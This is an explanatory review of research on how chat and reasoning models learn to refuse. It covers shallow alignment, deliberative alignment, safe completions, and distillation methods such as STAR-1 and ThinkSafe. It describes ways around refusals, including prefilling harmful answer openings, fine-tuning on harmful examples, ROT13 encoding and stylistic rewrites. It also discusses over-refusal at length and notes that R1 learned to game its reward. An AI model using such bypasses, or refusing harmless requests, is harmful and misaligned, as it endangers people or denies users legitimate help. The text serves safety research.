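# Whether reasoning models take in content restrictions differently from chat models

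## How chat and reasoning models learn restrictions, and how to compare them

Developers train large language models to withhold some of what they could write. For example, a model may decline to explain how to rob a house, and a model made in China may decline to discuss certain political events. Content restrictions are the rules behind such refusals, whether a developer or a government sets them.

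Until late 2024, almost everyone who used a language model used a chat model, which starts its answer as soon as it has read the request. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 first write out a chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, and then answer. The trace made models much better at mathematics and programming. It also raised the hope that a model might notice when an innocent-sounding request is dangerous or an alarming one is harmless, and so apply its rules with more judgement. OpenAI based a training method, deliberative alignment, on that hope. However, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, cite several studies in which reasoning models refused less firmly or the trace gave attackers a new weakness to exploit.

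### One request, two kinds of model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. The reply began "I cannot fulfill your request" and ran to 325 tokens, but the first two words more or less settled the outcome. A chat model writes no reasoning before its answer. Once it has read the request, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, and that token is already part of the answer the user sees. A refusal follows almost automatically after "I cannot", and help usually follows "Sure, here's".

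A reasoning model given the same request writes its first tokens in the trace, between markers that open and close the thinking. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that such a model could settle on refusal at the start of the trace, anywhere inside it, or at the step from trace to answer. With the burglary request, the trace might open by calling the request a crime, which would already settle the outcome. It might raise the possibility that the user is a homeowner without a key, and alternate between helping and refusing. Or it might go through types of lock without reaching a verdict, and the refusal would appear only in the answer. The user could see the same apology in all three cases.

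Yamaguchi and colleagues print a trace from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Asked how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, the model wrote in its reasoning that its policy on "Illicit behavior" disallowed the request and that it had to refuse. It then gave the user a one-sentence apology. The model appears to be following a rule, but only an experiment can show whether the written reasoning produced the refusal.

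### How the training works

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model in two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, some of them refusals. Preference training then makes it more likely to give responses that people or other models rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model. Developers use all of these techniques to teach refusal.

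Training for reasoning models adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a trace and an answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful outputs more likely. The simplest example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained directly from a base model without SFT. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and training compared each output's reward with the group's average. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither part of the reward concerned harm, so any effect on the model's willingness to help with harmful requests is a side effect.

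R1 itself went through more training stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable example traces, ran RLVR, fine-tuned again on a mix of reasoning and general data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. That last round used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored the trace and the answer together, while the helpfulness reward was based only on the answer. DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could teach the model to game the reward.

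Many reasoning models never went through RLVR and instead learned by distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on roughly 800,000 samples from the large one. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that these small models had no reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek documents no safety training for them either. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also got its reasoning by distillation, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had reinforcement learning, including on safety. Many developers combine the two methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starting with SFT on filtered traces from existing models before they move on to reinforcement learning. The term "reasoning model" therefore covers both models that learned to reason through reward and models that learned by imitating other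 models. Much of the open research uses distilled models because they are small and free to download, and it isn't obvious that the results carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

In chat models, refusal training seems to have changed mainly the opening of the answer, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases, but only 2.1% when it was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the same method reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can therefore already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can make a model look mostly safe just by making a few opening words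 more likely.

To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared each aligned model with its base model along a set of harmful answers, token by token. At position $k$ they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

which is a measure of how far the two models' predictions for the next token differ, given the request $x$ and the part of the harmful answer $y$ written so far. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

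The training methods explain why. People who write examples for SFT don't write answers that start explaining how to commit a burglary and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one. Refusals learned this way are easy to bypass. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps.

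Adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal made the refusals deeper, and often made the model more robust to common attacks. The shallowness therefore comes from the training method, which has been slow to change. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes most current safety methods as relying on the first few tokens, and cites a finding that the first refusing token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal.

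In a reasoning model, the first few tokens belong to the trace. This could help, since a model that starts badly has hundreds of tokens in which to recover before the user gets an answer. Or the opening of the trace might fix the outcome, as the opening of the answer does in a chat model, and the rest of the trace might only fill in reasons.

### Harm policies and political censorship

Nearly every developer restricts burglary advice, but some other restrictions are specific to one company or one state. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared kind global censorship and the specific kind local censorship. Censorship is global if R1 and a set of reference models such as o1, Gemini and Llama all refuse a topic, and local if only R1 refuses or gives a slanted answer. Globally censored topics include weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and sexual material involving children.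 R1 refused to answer a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it recited Beijing's position when asked for the background to Taiwan's independence movement. In both cases it left its reasoning trace empty, a pattern known as thought suppression.

A study of political censorship may mostly measure a model's harm policy if it doesn't filter out ordinary harmful requests. Naseh and colleagues found only one existing set of test prompts on sensitive Chinese topics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of its 1,156 prompts, and many in the set were ordinary harmful requests in a Chinese setting. The researchers built their own set, discarding every prompt that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that only R1 censored.

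Safety training and censorship are the same thing as far as training goes. Cyberey and Evans (2025) argue in *Steering the CensorShip* that both aim to stop outputs the trainer doesn't want, and that which word people use depends on their values. Chinese regulation treats both as safety. A national standard in force since November 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 safety risks. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal and "unhealthy" information, and answer all others. DeepSeek helped draft it. The introductory note to another of CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* translations, of a draft standard on data labelling, explains that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

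*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft of the main standard, describes how developers were to test for this. A model had to refuse more than 95% of a bank of questions that call for refusal. Those questions covered only political and discrimination risks, and developers had to update them monthly as censorship directives changed. Reasoning may plausibly matter more for restrictions on things like burglary instructions than for restrictions set by these directives, because a model can work out from general knowledge why burglary instructions are a problem but has to have learned what the current directive says.

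### Three questions in place of one

To "internalize" a restriction is to follow it without seeing it in the prompt, including in cases unlike those in training. Nobody can measure that directly, but researchers can divide it into questions they can test.

- **Is it robust?** Does the restriction hold when the same request comes in new words, another language or a different context?
- **Is it brittle?** Does a small change that shouldn't matter make the model help with something harmful, or refuse something harmless?
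- **Is it visible?** Does the trace show the model applying the restriction?

The first two overlap but can differ. A model might keep refusing an English request after every small edit, yet help anyone who asks in Zulu. Plain question-and-answer tests catch neither problem. Bit Wise notes that the Chinese draft did not require attempts to trick the model, so a model could pass and still give way to a user who claimed to be doing research.

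Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style. The higher figure is a worst case, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Some of the styles also encode the request, so a model can look safe only because it failed to decode it.

Visibility applies only to reasoning models. It is also the easiest of the three to misread, because a trace can include rules that had no influence on the answer and omit rules that the model followed.

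### Counting harmful help and needless refusals

The usual measure of failure is the unsafe rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model gives real help with. A judge, normally another language model, decides whether a response counts as real help. The counterpart measure is over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a model should help a user who has lost the keys to their own house and asks how to get in, even though a burglar might ask a similar question. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes the two measures as in tension, and a good model needs to be low on both.

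Suppose three models each face 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 30% |
| C | 4% | 5% |

On unsafe rate alone, B and C look equally good and both beat A. But only C got better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones, while B mostly started refusing more of both. If 10 out of every 1,000 real requests are harmful, moving from A to B prevents 0.6 harmful answers but causes about 250 more refusals of legitimate requests. Someone might accept that trade for advice on weapons that could kill thousands, but not for most topics. Over-refusal alone is just as misleading, because a model that answers every request, including the harmful ones, has an over-refusal rate of zero.

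The unsafe rate also depends on which parts of the output researchers score and how they count responses that never reach a final answer. Latif and colleagues report separate rates for the answer alone, for the trace or the answer, and for the complete output, because a trace can contain harmful instructions even when the model refuses in its answer. This affects any comparison with chat models, which have no trace to score. Missing answers can also change the rate. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused any more prompts.

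Studies also use different judges, and Latif and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates between them. Ri and colleagues have four classifiers vote on whether an answer is a refusal. That is slightly different from whether it gives harmful help, since some answers apologise and then comply. Latif and colleagues ran no dedicated over-refusal test and say that one is needed, so their unsafe rates can't distinguish better judgement from a general change in how often a model refuses.

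### Reasoning training and safety data change together

The natural way to compare chat and reasoning models is to measure refusals in one of each, built from the same base model. Such pairs usually differ in their safety data as well as in their reasoning training, so either could cause a difference in refusals.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually clear example of the problem because the institute published its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model, Think, and a chat model, Instruct. The counts below are totals across the paper's three sources of safety prompts. The scores are those the paper reports for the 7-billion-parameter versions, and higher scores mean safer models.

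| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts in SFT | 89,642 (4.0% of the data) | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Safety prompts in DPO | 11,881 (5.9%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| Safety score after SFT | 65.8 | 89.5 |
| Safety score after DPO | 67.7 | 89.9 |
| Safety score after reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 87.6 |

Think finished 17 points behind Instruct, but the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. It was already almost 24 points after SFT, before either model had done any reinforcement learning, and it shrank from then on, so RLVR didn't cause it. Instruct also saw more safety examples, including more than twice as many in the DPO stage. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the traces and answers to Think's safety prompts, so Think partly learned R1's way of handling them. The institute started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, so Instruct had learned to write long traces before it learned to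 answer without them.

Counting safety prompts isn't enough to answer the question either, because ordinary training data can teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found such examples in Dolci, the Olmo 3 training collection. It also found that performance on two safety benchmarks got worse through DPO. Latif and colleagues, who compared Think and Instruct directly, therefore decline to attribute the difference to reasoning.

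The same problem is more pronounced when comparing a distilled R1 model with an ordinary Llama chat model, because the distilled model has no documented safety training and the Llama chat model had a lot.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Some models have a thinking mode that turns the reasoning trace on or off, so both settings share the same weights and the same safety data. But even with its trace off, a model that learned to reason may behave differently from a chat model that never did. Training experiments can hold the safety data fixed and vary only the reasoning, though mostly on small models. Sampling many traces for one request shows whether the reasoning changes the outcome within a single model, but not how the corresponding chat model would have answered.

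## Training a model to reason over a written policy

Deliberative alignment is a direct attempt to make a model internalize its restrictions. The developer uses the text of a policy in training and then leaves it out of the prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes successful jailbreaks and needless refusals to two features of ordinary safety training. It says that chat models have to respond at once, even to borderline requests, and that they are never shown the rules they are supposed to follow. In RLHF, and in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model rates responses against written principles, the rules are used only to help produce labels, so the model has to infer what is allowed from many labeled examples.

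Deliberative alignment gives the model both time to think and a policy to think about. OpenAI used it for o1 and its successor, o3.

### Putting the policy in and taking it out

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. The safety training then has four steps:

1. The model receives a request on a sensitive topic together with the written policy for that topic, and writes a trace and an answer. With the policy in front of it, the model tends to cite it in the trace.
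2. A judge, which is another model that can read the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the trace and the answer.
4. The model practises on further requests through reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge that can still read the policy.

No person writes the traces or answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Deliberative Alignment*, think this will matter more as models become more capable, because fewer people will be qualified to label the models' outputs.

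Step 3 tests whether the model has internalized the policy. For the request about breaking into a house, the model can read a policy on illicit behavior in step 1, so its trace might note that the policy rules out instructions for crimes but allows general advice on home security. In step 3 the model sees only the request and has to learn to produce the same trace. Because the input no longer mentions a policy, the model can predict those sentences only if its weights now hold some of the policy's content. Researchers call this kind of training context distillation.

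If the policy were still in the prompt, a correct refusal would show only that the model can apply a policy it is given. Without the policy there, a correct refusal shows that the model retained something from training. It may have learned the rule, in which case it should correctly handle unfamiliar requests, both those the policy allows and those it prohibits. Or it may have learned to write a few sentences about policy and then refuse whenever a request looks alarming.

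OpenAI's own example looks more like a learned rule. A user wrote a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and told o1 to answer without printing the decoded message. In its trace, o1 decoded the request, which was for a way to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. It wrote "Let's check the policy", noted that running such a site might be legal but that evading the police was a different matter, and concluded that the user was trying to trick it. The user saw a one-line refusal. OpenAI also trained its open-weight GPT-OSS models with deliberative alignment, and in the trace about the fentanyl laboratory, GPT-OSS-20B likewise names a policy and then refuses.

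### The comparison with GPT-4o

In 2024 OpenAI compared o1 with its own chat model GPT-4o and two others, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests included StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that OpenAI combined with jailbreaks, and XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. o1 gave less harmful help than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, so it didn't simply become more cautious, as model B did in the invented example above. The summary says that o1 "dramatically outperforms" GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety report that came with the model, is more measured and credits deliberative alignment with the best results on "certain benchmarks".

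All four models are long out of date, and the comparison did not isolate a single cause. o1 could reason, had learned the text of the policy, was trained on different safety data and was more capable in general. Any of these differences could have produced the gain.

Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of the training to see what it contributed. They found that fine-tuning on the traces gave the model a strong starting point for safety reasoning, which reinforcement learning then refined. Because both stages draw on the policy, removing one can show how much that stage contributed, but not whether the policy text mattered or whether any additional safety training would have worked as well.

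Deliberative Alignment reports that its safety training generalized strongly to requests in languages and encodings the training had left out. This is better evidence of internalization, because a model that had only memorized what harmful English requests look like should have failed. But the ROT13 trace suggests a less impressive explanation. Once o1 had decoded the message, it had a plain English request of a kind it had probably seen many times in training. Reasoning may have helped by turning an unfamiliar input into a familiar one, without the model having learned the restriction any more deeply. That would still be a real gain in robustness, and one a chat model would find hard to match because it has nowhere to decode the message before answering.

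The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepted that the method worked well against jailbreaks, since most of those he had seen would fail against a model that checked for them. But the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests had been designed to beat models without deliberative alignment, and he expected new ones aimed at the chain of thought. He worried more that the method teaches a model to comply with a document. He thought it helps a model already inclined to follow the rules make fewer mistakes, but its results can be no better than the rules themselves.

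Guan and colleagues hoped their method would train models to be "right for the right reasons", but refusal benchmarks measure only whether the model's response was right.

### From refusals to safe completions

Less than a year later, OpenAI itself published an example of o3 getting the reasons wrong. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same electrical specifications, those needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One was worded as an engineering exercise. o3 treated it as a design calculation and answered in full, and the published part of the trace doesn't mention policy. The other asked more bluntly how to light the charge, and o3 recalled a policy against helping people make or use weapons and refused.

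So o3 had retained the rule, but in this case it recalled the rule only when the wording sounded dangerous. OpenAI chose this one pair of prompts to illustrate a problem, so it shows that a model can retain a policy and still apply it inconsistently when the wording changes, but not how often that happens.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the brittleness to the refusal training. o3 had learned to judge the user's intent and comply or refuse accordingly, which works badly when the intent is unclear and the danger depends on how detailed the answer is. Their alternative, safe completions, focuses on how much the model can safely say. OpenAI used it for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

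The new method keeps the first half of deliberative alignment. A reasoning model still writes traces with the policy in its prompt, a judge still filters them, and fine-tuning still happens without the policy. The instructions now offer three options, though: answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models score the final answer, one for helpfulness $h$ and one for safety $s$, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

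$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores for three possible answers to the pyrotechnics question, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and a pointer to fire-safety standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, so the model learns to look for the most useful answer the policy allows. When GPT-5 got the engineering version of the request, it withheld the specifications and pointed the user to the relevant standards and to manufacturers' data. Neither reward model scores the trace, so reinforcement learning didn't directly reward GPT-5 for reasoning that merely sounded compliant. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1, by contrast, covered the trace as well as the answer.

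To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The versions had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training aimed at refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when the intent was plainly harmless or plainly malicious. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, a drop the researchers attributed to less severe failures. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of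 comparisons, against 30%.

This experiment is much better controlled than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o. It didn't test chat models, since both versions were reasoning models that had learned the policy. But it shows that reasoning and knowledge of the policy together leave much of a model's behavior undetermined, and that behavior also depends on what the developer rewards.

GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

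OpenAI also rewrote the rules. Its earlier policy on crime required models to refuse anything resembling a request for advice or instructions. Yuan and colleagues call this appropriate for early models that didn't reason, but too crude for models that can handle more nuance. Under the new policy, the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Anyone who compares a recent OpenAI reasoning model with an older chat model is therefore partly comparing two policies, and a refusal that was correct under the old policy may now count as over-refusal.

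### Learning the policy from another model's traces

OpenAI's model learned from its own traces. Most researchers outside the large companies instead train a chat model, the student, on traces from a stronger reasoning model, the teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested how much of the teacher's safety the student learns.

The study used seven teachers, mostly distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Only the teachers saw the policy. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. This mismatch remained after a further round of reinforcement learning.

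A weak teacher could also badly damage a student's general abilities. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from the smallest teacher, its scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by 48% to 57%. The student had copied the much weaker model's way of reasoning along with the safety lesson, so a fall in its unsafe rate might partly reflect a general loss of ability.

The students also applied their restrictions inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Of the prompts that drew at least one unsafe response from a student, a large share drew safe responses more than half the time. The unsafe responses often contained reasoning too. A single refusal from such a model is weak evidence that it has a rule, since its next response to the same prompt may be unsafe.

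To find out where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the chat model it had been before training. They used the same kind of measure as Qi and colleagues, averaged over all tokens of the prompt and response. The two models' predictions differed less on unsafe responses than on safe ones. Comparing the models' internal activations at the last token separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly than comparing their predictions did. They conclude that the unsafe behavior is left over from the original chat model.

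That conclusion is plausible, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The training taught the students a new way of responding to harmful requests, so any response that doesn't use it will tend to look more like the original model's. If so, the measurement shows where the training failed, but not that a particular old habit caused the failure.

The signal is useful in any case. Pathmanathan and Huang had the students write eight responses and kept the one whose activations were least like the original model's. This reduced the rate of successful attacks on three jailbreak benchmarks by 28%, 31% and 35% on average. The reductions were 22%, 35% and 48% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning hadn't removed the problem. Choosing one of the eight at random made almost no difference. The method also lowered scores on two standard tests of general ability by about 8% and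 11%. One model, Llama Guard, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the results, so the results may overstate how safe the trained students are.

### STAR-1, SafePath and ThinkSafe

Other researchers have tried to give open reasoning models similar training at low cost. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* follows nearly the same method as OpenAI, with guidelines in the prompt, a filter and then context distillation. In STAR-1, a large teacher model writes traces guided by a policy, and a judge picks the best 1,000 for training. SafePath only trains the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and does not train the rest of the trace.

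Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, compared STAR-1, SafePath and several other methods with their own, which uses neither a teacher model nor a policy. They put a two-sentence instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a trace and a refusal, Llama Guard filters the results, and the model trains on the remaining examples with the instruction removed. For harmless requests, it trains on its own ordinary answers. The procedure resembles deliberative alignment, with the instruction to refuse in place of the policy.

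Their argument for using the model's own responses is mathematical. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution over responses to a request, $\alpha$ the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of the responses that pass. For any set of training targets $q$ that all pass the filter,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

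The left side measures how far the training pulls the model from its original behavior. The first term on the right is unavoidable. If one response in ten passes, it is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. The second term is zero if the model learns from its own passing responses, and positive if it learns from a teacher whose responses have a different distribution. The instruction to refuse also shifts the distribution somewhat, so the result holds exactly only for harmless requests. The result doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be safe or reason well.

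The table gives results for two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models. The unsafe rate is the mean of the three unsafe rates that Lee and colleagues report, and the reasoning score is average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks. DirectRefusal, a baseline, trains the model to refuse after a fixed, uninformative thought.

| Training | Qwen3: unsafe | Qwen3: over-refusal | Qwen3: reasoning | R1 distill: unsafe | R1 distill: over-refusal | R1 distill: reasoning |
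|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| SafePath | 27.1% | 1.2% | 78.6% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 66.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

SafePath barely changed either model's unsafe rate, so an opening sentence about safety seems to do little by itself. STAR-1 made both models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 22.4% on the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, but only from zero to 1.2% on the smallest distilled R1 model, with 1.5 billion. ThinkSafe did best on Qwen3-8B by a wide margin, but Llama Guard was used both to filter its training data and to score its harmfulness, which gives it an advantage over methods that used a different filter.

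STAR-1 led to a lower unsafe rate than ThinkSafe on the distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters, but also to more over-refusal and weaker reasoning. On the smaller distilled models, ThinkSafe was safer. The best method therefore depends on the model and on how its user weighs harmful answers against needless refusals.

A teacher and student of similar size can still be poorly matched. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on data from a distilled R1 model of about the same size, Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

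### Policy knowledge, imitation or more safety data

ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate by more than three quarters without showing the model any policy, which is strong evidence that a model can become safer without learning a written one. Lee and colleagues assume that the model already knew from earlier training what counts as harmful and mostly needed to act on that knowledge, and they warn that the method may fail on a model without that background. Their assumption seems right for burglary or weapons, where general knowledge covers much of what a model needs. A written policy should matter more for rules that nobody could guess, such as exactly how much OpenAI lets a model say about car theft.

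The safety reasoning seems to contribute something beyond the refusals that follow it. Lee and colleagues repeated ThinkSafe's training with the reasoning traces deleted from the refusals, and report a combined failure rate that averages the three unsafe rates and over-refusal. Without the traces, this rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in the distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 19.1% to 33.7% in the one with 8 billion. But in Qwen3-0.6B it fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. The researchers suspect that switching between reasoning on harmless requests and not reasoning on harmful ones disrupts what the larger models had learned. If so, the traces help by keeping the format consistent, and their content may matter less.

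In the table, DirectRefusal and STAR-1 left Qwen3-8B with almost the same unsafe rate, but DirectRefusal caused more than five times as much over-refusal. Learning to reason about a policy may mainly help a model recognize requests that it shouldn't refuse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two methods also used different training data.

Including reasoning in the training data doesn't prevent over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) adapted ThinkSafe to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. After training on refusals alone, the model refused 84.75% of the manipulative requests, up from 9.47%. Its unsafe rate on general benchmarks, which have little to do with politics, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, or from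 5 to 185 of the 250 harmless requests. The model probably learned to refuse almost anything that resembled a sensitive request, since examples about political persuasion can't have taught it a whole safety policy.

López-Ávila and colleagues reduced refusals of legitimate requests by adding training pairs on the same topic, one manipulative and one legitimate. On new pairs, the model refused 4.16% of the legitimate requests, down from 32.94%, and 87.72% of the manipulative ones, down from 91.88%. It learned a fairly fine boundary from examples, without reading a rule, whereas OpenAI had argued that models struggle to infer a boundary from labeled examples and should read the rule instead. However, the test pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs.

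There is also some evidence that models imitate their training traces rather than learn the rule. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment with STAR-1 on a multilingual reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's safety in other languages could depend on whether its training traces had also been in those languages, which shouldn't matter much if it had learned the rule itself. A larger model might be better at separating the rule from the language, as o1 apparently was with languages missing from its safety training.

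Ri and colleagues found that this kind of safety training adds little real deliberation. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) that even recent OpenAI models refuse less often when they must infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. We would expect neither result if the models understood a rule well and checked each request against it.

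More and better-chosen safety data probably explains most of the gains in the open models, and the traces explain some of the rest. There is stronger evidence that OpenAI's models learned their policy, because o3 could recall a specific rule that wasn't in its prompt, but this doesn't show that the rule guides its behavior. A direct test would train two copies of a model on policies that differ in a single clause, using the same requests and the same number of refusals, and then try both on new cases that fall under that clause. If the copies had learned their policies, they should disagree on those cases and agree on nearly everything else.

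## What reasoning training does to refusals a model already has

Earlier research showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Reasoning training might do the same, even though most of it has nothing to do with safety. For example, a model that refused to explain how to burgle a house might explain it after training on algebra problems. Experiments that start from one model and vary the training can show whether reasoning training weakens refusals, and whether it matters how the model learns to reason.

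### One starting model, two kinds of training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. Six were trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one on programming. The other two were trained with SFT on reasoning traces, OpenThinker-32B on about 114,000 and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. Both SFT models and one of the RLVR models started from the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

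Every model answered 1,418 prompts from five sets. The largest set had 1,000 harmful requests of many kinds, and the others covered hate speech, physical danger, other harmful questions and controversial topics such as immigration. One judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and another classified the answer as harmful or not. Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting model on the same prompts, to separate the effect of training from any harmfulness the starting model already had.

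After RLVR, the harm score barely changed (−0.019, 95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006), and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. After SFT, the harm score rose by 0.83, and the share of harmful answers rose by almost 25 percentage points.

The average for RLVR hides a pattern, though. The table pools the five sets, weighting each by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
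|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RLVR, programming | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
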